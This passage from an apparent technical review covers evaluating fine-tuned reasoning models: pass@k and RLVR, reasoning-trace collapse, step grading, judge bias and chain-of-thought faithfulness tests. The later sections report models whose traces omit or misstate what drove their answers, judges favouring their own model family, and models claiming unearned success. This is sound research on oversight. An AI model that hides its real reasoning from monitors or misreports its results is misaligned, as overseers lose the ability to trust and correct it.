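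Results varied more on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated tasks. On hard graph colouring, the first ProRL model solved 96% in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks (arc_1d, boxnet and graph_color_vertex20), ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

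Those three tasks are the best evidence that RLVR can expand the set of problems a model can solve. An ideal test would use tasks designed so that the starting model scores zero at any practical k. Wu's team instead used existing puzzles, focusing on those that ProRL's developers had identified as hard for the starting model.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address the lack of signal on impossible problems directly. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, a group of G answers contains both successes and failures with probability

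1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.001 per attempt, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer, and GRPO learns nothing from a group without one. Each of the three training rounds therefore begins by sampling 256 answers per problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. The model then trains on 20 to 43 solutions from a teacher model, about half or more of which are for problems it failed in all 256 attempts. The round ends with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

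Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, and the trained version solved 226 of these. The trained version failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

The training mixes distillation with reinforcement learning because it uses the teacher's solutions, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone extend ability. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which Wen's team trusted to judge traces, got only 15.2% on MATH-500 and 0% on AIME 2024 in one attempt. The paper doesn't state a token limit, and a short one could cause scores this low. If so, some of the newly solved problems may be ones where the model learned to finish its answer within the limit.

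### Evidence from 2026

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measures the effect of token limits. The study compares 20 models trained by reinforcement learning, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they started from, using eight answers to each physics or mathematics problem. It divides the change in accuracy into three parts. Finishing is the change from reaching an answer within the token limit, and reliability is the change from being right more often once finished. Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same figure with the two models swapped. Leaving reach aside:

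change = (change in finishing rate × trained model's accuracy when finished) + (starting model's finishing rate × change in accuracy when finished)

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right. Accuracy rises from 30% to 49.5%. Finishing more answers accounts for 16.5 points of the gain, and getting more of the finished answers right accounts for the other 3.

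With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which often cut the starting models off, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When the limit was high enough, the gain was mostly in reliability, and reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% of them remained in that group after more sampling or a reading of the answers. This is strong evidence against large gains in reach, although the definition of reach excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once.

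Two smaller results agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. A single problem on a 30-problem test would account for that drop.

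By contrast, *KARL* (2026) reports that training on multi-step agent tasks taught GLM 4.5 Air new abilities. The trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in 16. But a model that had only learned to use its old abilities more reliably could also lead at small k. In the two-problem example, the tuned model scores higher in one attempt than the starting model does in three, even though it can no longer solve one of the problems. Other curves crossed only after hundreds of attempts, so 16 are too few to settle whether the training added new abilities.

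*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents stronger evidence for its modified training objective, which raised pass@k even at very large k in most of its tests. The model trained with this objective solved three problems that neither the starting model nor a version trained with GRPO solved. Changing what the reward measures may also preserve variety. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give several distinct answers in one response and rewarded it for each correct one, which improved coverage on medical, factual and programming questions. These results suggest that the loss of coverage comes from particular training methods and can be avoided.

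The dispute is partly about what it means to say, as many researchers do, that reinforcement learning only "sharpens" a model. In the strict sense, sharpening makes likely answers more likely, whether they are right or wrong. In a looser sense, it makes the model give right answers more often when it already gives them occasionally. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained three small models by strict sharpening and got limited gains. Adding a reward for correctness helped much more, so strict sharpening alone can't explain the gains in their tests. This doesn't show that the models gained new abilities, because a correctness reward can also work by sharpening in the looser sense.

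The difference between making a solution more likely and adding a new one is also a matter of degree. A model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so "unable to solve" can only mean unable within a given number of attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that leaves the dispute open, cites evidence that reinforcement learning hardly changes the model's choices at most points in a text. But a few changes can greatly raise the success rate. If a solution depends on five decisions that the starting model gets right 10% of the time each, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises each to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. The starting model could already make each correct choice, but for any practical purpose the solution is new.

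The evidence therefore suggests that, for models of up to 32 billion parameters, ordinary RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve in some attempts, and that it does enable the model to solve new problems, but uncommonly.

### Choosing k and reading the curves

Guessing sets the first limit on k. If a blind guess is right with probability g, the probability that at least one of k guesses is right is 1 − (1 − g)^k, which should stay small. For AIME it passes 5% at about 50 attempts, so using a larger k requires checking the reasoning traces. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time, which makes pass@k nearly useless for multiple choice.

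When k is small, a model can fail every attempt at a problem that it would occasionally solve. Cai and colleagues calculate that after k failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). This chance could still be as high as 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. An evaluator who claims that a model can't solve a problem should state this limit. For a claim about practical use, it is enough to test as many attempts as users could make in practice.

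Drawing several times more than k answers per problem helps, because a problem that a model has a 1-in-1,024 chance of solving will appear solved in only 63% of runs with 1,024 attempts. The evaluator should also list which problems were gained and lost after fine-tuning, then sample new answers to them from both models. Both models need suitable token limits and temperatures.

The table gives the reading that each pattern allows when those conditions hold.

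| Pattern | What it supports | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model leads at k = 1, curves meet at large k | More reliable use of existing abilities | Lucky answers may lift the starting model |
| Tuned model leads at k = 1, trails at large k | More reliability, less coverage | The same, and noise on small tests |
| Tuned model leads at every k tested, but the gap is closing | No conclusion about new abilities | The curves may cross at a larger k |
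| Tuned model keeps a steady lead at large k, with checked traces or code | Wider reach within that number of attempts | Errors by the judge, or a teacher's solutions in training |
| Starting model never succeeds at large k, tuned model often does | The strongest sign of a new ability | Format failures, or test answers seen in training |

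## Grading the reasoning trace

Accuracy and pass@k measure only answers, so an evaluator has to grade the reasoning traces to find out whether fine-tuning also improved the steps that lead to those answers. This isn't possible if the model stops writing traces, which ordinary fine-tuning can cause.

### Checking that there is a trace

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. The training responses contained an explanation and an answer but no separate reasoning trace. The researchers call a trace valid if it is complete, nonempty and separable from the answer. "Well-formed" is a clearer term, since such a trace can still contain mistakes. An empty trace has reasoning tags with nothing between them, a missing trace can't be found, and a truncated trace starts but doesn't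 finish.

The table shows results on 256 questions from each test, before and after fine-tuning with each model's default data format.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Well-formed traces | Accuracy with a well-formed trace | Faults afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 28.9% → 54.1% | 73.0% → 0% | 39.6% → – | Empty 100% |
| | GSM8K | 95.3% → 79.5% | 98.4% → 60.2% | 96.8% → 98.4% | Empty 21.7%, truncated 18.2% |
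| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 23.8% → 19.9% | 83.6% → 59.2% | 28.5% → 33.6% | Truncated 40.8% |
| | GSM8K | 96.5% → 41.4% | 99.6% → 44.9% | 96.9% → 92.2% | Truncated 55.1% |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 32.4% → 54.5% | 57.4% → 0.2% | 51.7% → – | Missing 99.8% |
| | GSM8K | 85.9% → 69.9% | 93.8% → 58.6% | 89.2% → 76.0% | Missing 41.4% |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 34.0% → 53.5% | 73.0% → 0% | 46.5% → – | Missing 100% |
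| | GSM8K | 94.5% → 92.4% | 100% → 99.4% | 94.5% → 92.5% | Almost none |

On chemistry, three of the models gained about 20 points or more in accuracy but almost entirely stopped writing traces. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would report a success. On a programming test, only Llama-R1-8B stopped writing traces in many of its answers.

Accuracy can also fall for a reason that the overall figure hides. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the share of well-formed traces from 98% to 30%, and the model is right 82% of the time with a trace and 60% without one, both before and after. Then

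accuracy before = 0.98 × 0.82 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.82

accuracy after = 0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.67

The drop to 0.67 suggests that the model reasons worse, when in fact it reasons just as well but less often.

Qwen3-8B's GSM8K results look like this case, but the detailed rates suggest that most of the lost accuracy came from traces the model started and never finished. If all the truncated responses count as wrong, the responses with an empty trace must have been right about 93% of the time, so skipping the reasoning accounts for little of the loss.

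Llama-R1-8B kept a well-formed trace on every GSM8K question when the training examples included an empty pair of reasoning tags, yet its accuracy still fell to 70.1%. Losing traces is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its decline.

Accuracy among well-formed traces also has a selection problem, because the fine-tuned model may keep writing well-formed traces only on easier questions. The evaluator should compare this accuracy with the starting model's accuracy on the same questions.

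No data format kept reasoning traces well-formed in every model. On GSM8K, 96.3% of Qwen3-8B's traces were well-formed when its training examples had no reasoning tags, compared with 60.2% when they had empty ones. Empty tags worked better for Olmo-3-7B (79.7% against 44.9%) and Llama-R1-8B (100% against 58.6%).

Twist and colleagues also tried loss masking, which leaves the empty tags in the example but excludes them from the training loss, so that training doesn't reward the model for writing an empty trace. With masking, 81.4% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry traces and 99.8% of its GSM8K traces were well-formed. But the model improved less on the new task, reaching 42.8% accuracy in chemistry instead of 54.1%. Masking did not help Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K, where 69.3% of its traces were well-formed, fewer than with unmasked empty tags.

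Adding traces written by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to the training data preserved nearly all of the other three models' traces, but only 21.9% of Olmo's on GSM8K. Olmo's unfinished GSM8K traces almost always stopped well before the token limit, so a higher limit would not have fixed them.

### Labelling the steps

The next task is to split each trace into steps and label them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a widely used test of this, from 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. They found that line breaks don't reliably show where a step ends, since some models break after every line and others write long paragraphs. They therefore had a language model reinsert the breaks, and removed any solution whose final answer changed.

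Fine-tuning can lower the percentage of steps that contain a mistake without improving the reasoning. If it makes a model divide the same argument into 20 short steps instead of 10 long ones, a single mistake affects 5% of the steps instead of 10%. Comparing the percentage of traces with no mistake before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem, because that percentage doesn't depend on how many steps the argument is divided into.

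One ProcessBench problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that the cosine of n° equals the cosine of 568°. The table gives the main steps of a model's solution and labels each step twice, first for whether it is correct in itself and then for whether sound earlier steps support it.

| Step | Correct in itself | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine repeats every 360° | Yes | Yes |
| 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Yes | Yes |
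| cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | No | No |
| cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Yes | No, it continues from the mistake |

The third step contains the first error, because cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ. The correct answer is 152, not 28. The fourth step reasons correctly from a wrong result, so graders could reasonably disagree about how to label it. ProcessBench avoids such disputes because its task is only to identify the first error or conclude that there is none.

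Its score combines two rates. With a for the share of faulty solutions in which the grader finds the correct first error, and b for the share of sound solutions that it passes:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that passes everything has a = 0 and therefore an F1 of 0.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *AdvancedMathBench* that models' proofs often contain a small slip before the flaw that ruins the argument. Their experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as notation mistakes. The evaluator should record both the first error and the first fatal error, because fine-tuning might remove careless slips without repairing any arguments.

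### People, models and programs as graders

Researchers usually judge other graders by their agreement with human experts. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, the first large collection of human step labels, with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), about 95% of the data came from showing labellers the most convincing wrong solutions. That is an efficient way to collect training data, but it means the share of bad steps in PRM800K doesn't show how often models make mistakes.

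Experts also disagree about how to grade reasoning. ProcessBench had three people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise check each solution, and added up to two more until three agreed. It discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. The first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions it kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

A step verifier, or process reward model, is trained to score each step of a solution. Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels by continuing the solution from each step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Zheng and colleagues object that a model can reach a right answer from a wrong step, which makes the step look correct. On ProcessBench, one verifier trained this way, Math-Shepherd, had an average F1 of 31.5, while a verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5.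 The two verifiers differ in other ways too, but step labels still matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a Qwen verifier trained on a large set of step labels had the best overall result.

Automatic labels are also imperfect outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that 46 of 450 labels for a verifier of reasoning about software tests needed correction by hand.

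A general language model can also act as the judge, with the advantage that it can reason before giving a verdict. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini reached an F1 of 87.9 on ProcessBench. Kong's team tested newer models on a harder set of 888 model-written, university-level proofs that experts had already graded. The table shows the percentage of valid proofs each model accepted and the percentage of invalid proofs it rejected. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis.

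| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

These proofs are harder to grade than most because the researchers selected ones that a verifier had graded inconsistently. Even so, a judge that accepts more than 60% of invalid proofs is too unreliable to be the only grader.

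Kong and colleagues got better results by training a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations, plus corrected proofs, and rewarding it for finding the right errors. Their system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, for a balanced F1 of 82.1. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. The test is small, and the training data may have included other proofs of the same problems, so the system might do worse on new problems.

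Formal proof checking is the most reliable method where it applies. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that models can't yet use Lean reliably on hard research-level problems, and that some systems built for the task can cost more than $50 per problem. Lean also checks only the formal proof, so if a model fills a gap in an ordinary trace while translating it into Lean, the proof will pass even though the original trace was incomplete.

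*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a more modest alternative where a program checks whether each step has the required structure. This check needs no step labels, but it covers only rules that someone has written down.

Automatic text scores are easy to compute but are weak evidence. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the ROSCOE family of scores to rate traces from four recent models for faithfulness, informativeness and grammar. On GSM8K, when the prompt didn't include the correct answer, no score differed by more than 0.02 between models. ROSCOE's "faithfulness" also differs from the property defined earlier, because a score computed from the text of a trace can't show how the model reached its answer.

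The family is a poor measure of what fine-tuning did to reasoning because it includes grammar. Suppose training teaches a model to write full sentences, and its grammar score rises from 0.80 to 0.96 while three other scores stay the same. The average of the four rises by 0.04, though no reasoning step has improved. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, has the same weakness, because a trace can become more predictable just by using more conventional phrases.

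### How often the reasoning is faulty

ProcessBench gives the clearest figures for right answers with faulty reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, experts found an error in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from twelve open models released by 2024, so the percentages don't describe current models. The more useful finding is that the error rate rose with problem difficulty for all twelve models.

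Problems that ask for a proof are a stricter test, because there is often no final answer to guess. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts graded each attempt out of seven points. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problems.

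A final-answer test would have missed some of the mistakes. Models often noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted without proof that it always held, which can be enough to get a numerical answer right. Training on final answers may also have caused mistakes. On one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that every even number met the condition, then gave only 2 as its boxed answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that reward a single boxed answer.

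Those scores are now far out of date. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 scored 98% in MathArena's evaluation, which used a panel of language models followed by a manual review of every solution. The problems and the grading method were different, but those differences can't account for an improvement as large as 30% to 98%.

More advanced mathematics was still difficult in mid-2026. In Kong's tests, GPT-5.5 proved 64.5% of undergraduate problems and 48.9% of problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, according to the eight-check verifier. Of its 94 failed proofs, 44% went wrong in the overall strategy, for example by misreading the problem, and 28% in the reasoning. For the weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the figures were 27% and 46%. Graders who check only whether each line follows from the last could therefore miss the most common failure of a strong model.

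These proof studies measure how often a whole proof succeeds, so they don't update the ProcessBench percentages, which measure how often a model reaches a right answer through faulty steps. A developer who wants that percentage for a new model has to measure it.

### How graders go wrong

Petrov's team also had three models grade the USAMO solutions, using a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. Claude 3.7 was also far too generous. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the experts overall, but gave 41.3% more points to answers from OpenAI models. It gave OpenAI's o1-pro 12.8 points and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 12.0, although the experts had given them 1.2 and 12.6.

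This family bias can affect even a comparison between two versions of one model. If the fine-tuning data came from the judge's family, the tuned model may write more like the judge, and the bias will look like an improvement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns of a related problem, that the final evaluation is circular if it uses the same family of judges as the training reward.

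Presentation can also affect a judge's scores. As a judge, o3-mini gave its highest score, 23.8, to QwQ's solutions, which the experts scored at 1.2. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's short, simple attempts were easier for the judge to follow, while two models with more chaotic solutions got lower scores. A judge might also favour length or fluency. Fine-tuning changes all of these qualities, so the evaluator should check whether scores rise with length among traces that experts consider equally good.

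A judge may also solve the problem itself and compare answers without checking the steps, in which case it would pass any faulty trace that ends with the correct answer. Judges showed a related weakness in the proof results, where they often rejected an invalid proof without identifying the error. Counting only rejections with a sound explanation lowered the rejection rate by 12.3 points on average.

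The evidence is mixed on whether seeing the correct answer makes a judge more lenient. Ling's team asked four models to find faulty steps with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Of 12 comparisons, 11 showed no significant difference, and the other showed a tiny one. But the experiment didn't separate traces with right answers from traces with wrong ones, so it could have missed leniency towards those with right answers.

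A judge can also be too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. Fine-tuning a model to spell out routine steps could raise its score with such a judge even if its arguments were already sound.

Errors by the judge distort the size of a gain as well. If a share v of the traces is valid, the judge accepts a share s of the valid traces and rejects a share r of the invalid ones, then

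share accepted = v × s + (1 − v) × (1 − r)

The measured gain is therefore the true gain multiplied by s + r − 1, if s and r are the same for both models. With gpt-oss-120b's rates, this factor is about 0.34, so a rise in valid proofs from 20% to 50% would be measured as a rise from 68% to 78%.

The evaluator can reverse the calculation if s and r are known from a sample that experts have graded:

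estimated v = (share accepted + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

The correction fails if fine-tuning changes how often the judge accepts invalid proofs. Suppose 20% of proofs are valid both before and after training, but the tuned model's invalid proofs are more polished, and the judge rejects 30% of them instead of 39%. The share accepted will rise by about 7 points even though no more of the proofs are valid. The expert-graded sample must therefore include traces from both models, and the evaluator should estimate s and r separately for each.

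### A grading procedure

The following procedure guards against most of these errors. It starts after the evaluator has counted the well-formed, empty, missing and truncated traces from each model.

1. **Hide which model wrote each trace.** Mix traces from both models in random order, remove any names or tags that would identify them, and divide them into steps by the same rule. MathArena went further for the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition, where the official jury graded a model's solutions without knowing that a model had written them.

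2. **Hide the final answer where possible.** Twist's team had GPT-5 mini judge each step from only the problem and the steps before it. It judged 94 of 100 well-formed GSM8K traces from Qwen3-8B correct before fine-tuning and 92 of 100 afterwards, so the traces that survived were about as good as before. If the answer is part of the argument, graders can at least work without being told whether it is right. They should then read the whole trace once to look for errors of strategy.

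3. **Plant known errors.** Take traces that experts consider sound, change a number or remove a necessary condition, and count how many of the changes the grader finds. Some of the errors should leave the final answer unchanged, because a grader that only compares answers will miss those. Use traces from both models. With 100 planted errors in each model's traces and a detection rate of about 70%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so only a large difference would be noticeable.

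4. **Have two graders label the same sample, and report their agreement.** Raw agreement can be misleading when most steps are correct. If two graders each mark 90% of steps as correct at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

   kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Here, an observed agreement of 84% would give a kappa of only 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is also worth reporting for each type of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for information, another model audited the step labels. Kappa was 0.82 for answer steps but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added anything useful.

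5. **Report right and wrong answers separately.** Suppose 80% of right answers have a sound trace and no wrong answer does. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the overall share of sound traces rises from 32% to 48%, although a right answer is no more likely to have sound reasoning than before. The newly solved problems may also be harder, and harder problems have more faulty traces, so the fairest comparison uses the questions that both models answered correctly.

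A person should grade at least part of the sample, and more of it when the problems are difficult or the judge misses many planted errors. It takes a separate test to find out whether the model relied on its written argument to reach its answer.

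## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

To test whether a trace is faithful, an evaluator has to change the trace or the question and see what happens to the answer. Grading the steps isn't enough, because a trace can be correct without affecting the answer. For example, a model asked whether 91 is prime may already give "no" a probability of 0.99 before it writes anything, then write that 7 × 13 = 91 and answer "no".

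### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) described four tests that later studies still use. The researchers ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

An evaluator can cut the trace short, keeping only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and make the model answer after each cut. If these answers usually match the one given after the whole trace, the model had reached its answer early. The evaluator can also replace one sentence with a mistaken version, delete everything after it and let the model continue. In one of the researchers' examples, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all people own at least four. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't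 among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows how much each change affected the answers. A score of 0 means that the change never altered an answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Effect of cuts | Effect of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
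| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended most on its trace on tasks where it did worst without one. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so dependence on a trace doesn't mean the trace helps.

The other two tests looked for hidden uses of the trace. Replacing it with rows of dots did not raise accuracy above that of a direct answer, so the benefit of a trace doesn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. In the paraphrase test, a second model that couldn't see the question reworded the opening sentences, and the assistant continued from the reworded text. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the exact wording carried no hidden information. The researchers left the last sentences alone because these usually state the answer, which a paraphrase would preserve.

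A bad result on any of these tests can have a harmless explanation. If an answer survives a planted error, it may not depend on the trace, or the model may have corrected the error. If an answer changes when dots replace the trace, the unusual input alone may have caused the change. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) also cites a more general objection, that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how the model works internally.

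Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, reduces the ambiguity with a task where every edit has one predictable consequence. Four letters start in four boxes, and the model writes the contents of the boxes after each swap. Suppose it has written A, B, C, D, and the last swap exchanges boxes 1 and 4. The right answer is D, B, C, A. If the evaluator changes the written state to B, A, C, D, a model that relies on its trace will answer D, A, C, B. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters followed the altered state in 97% to 100% of cases. They could hardly solve the task any other way, because without a trace they did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps.

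A model's dependence on its trace also varies with its ability, which complicates comparisons before and after fine-tuning. On seven of the eight question sets used by Lanham's team, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Bentham and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the measurement on other model families and, according to Xin, found that dependence correlated strongly with accuracy once they corrected for models' preference for particular options. If fine-tuning raises accuracy, that alone may change the measured dependence.

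### Adding a hint to the question

A hint test checks whether the trace mentions something known to have influenced the answer. The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which put a bias into the worked examples in the prompt. The models' answers followed the bias, but their traces gave other reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) extended the test to reasoning models.

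The evaluator asks each question without a hint, then again with one, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Among the questions where the model switches to A, the evaluator measures the share of traces that mention the professor. Suppose the model switches on 50 questions and mentions the hint in 20 of the traces, a rate of 40%. If it would have switched to A on 10 of the 50 by chance, the hint didn't cause those switches, and the rate among the other 40 could be as high as 50%. Asking each question several times without the hint shows how often the model switches by chance.

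Results differ widely between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open models. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), their faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted these rates better than the number of parameters did.

A trace's failure to mention the hint is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any trace compresses a much larger computation, so an omission may make it incomplete without making it unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed another test of faithfulness. The two kinds of test can disagree because whether a trace mentions the hint doesn't determine whether the trace affects the answer.

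Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids them by looking for inconsistencies in ordinary use, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. Reasoning models did better than other models but were not entirely faithful.

### When an unfaithful trace is still informative

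A reader may not need a complete account of the model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues, as Korbak and colleagues do, that a trace should reveal most when the model can't do the task without it.

METR tested whether the answer depends on the trace in Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. The researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decipher. Of the 21,272 responses where the model needed a trace to decipher the clue, the researchers found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue.

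The result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", for example, a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR counts this trace as faithful under the lenient definition because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false source for it. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

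A separate model that saw the problem and the response, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the responses that had used one. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest solutions. If only 1% of responses used a clue, about four in five of the responses it flagged would be flagged wrongly. The high detection rate is still good evidence that traces contain useful information. However, the researchers had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

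The argument holds only while the model needs its trace. A developer who found traces informative before fine-tuning can't assume they still are, because training may have taught the model to do the task without one.

### Causal importance and sufficiency after RLVR

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR has this effect. They used GRPO to train an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, with 20,000 examples per task and up to 1,024 tokens per trace. They then measured two properties of the traces.

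Causal importance is a refined version of the cut test. The evaluator cuts the trace after every token and records pₖ, the probability that the model gives to its own final answer after the first k tokens. For a trace of T tokens:

causal importance = (1/T) × sum over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With m as the average of p and r:

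JS(p, r) = ½ × [p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)) + r ln(r/m) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − m))]

Suppose the model gives the answer a probability of 0.2 up to some point in the trace and 1 afterwards. The divergence is 0.42 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at every cut before that point and 0 at every cut after it. If the change comes 90% of the way through the trace, the score is 0.9 × 0.42, or about 0.38 nats. If it comes 30% of the way through, the score is about 0.13.

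A low score therefore doesn't prove that the answer didn't depend on the trace. One model might solve a problem in 300 tokens and stop after 333, while another does the same work and then writes 700 more tokens to check it. The first would score 0.38 and the second 0.13, though both needed the first 300 tokens. *Drop the Act* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model that keeps writing after it has settled on an answer from a trace that doesn't support the answer.

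Sufficiency measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace. The evaluator deletes any explicit statement of the answer, then asks a second model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to derive an answer from the trace, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is the share of traces for which the two answers match. The test is lenient because the second model may fill in missing steps. It can also fail a sound trace that refers to "the second row" of a table without reproducing the table.

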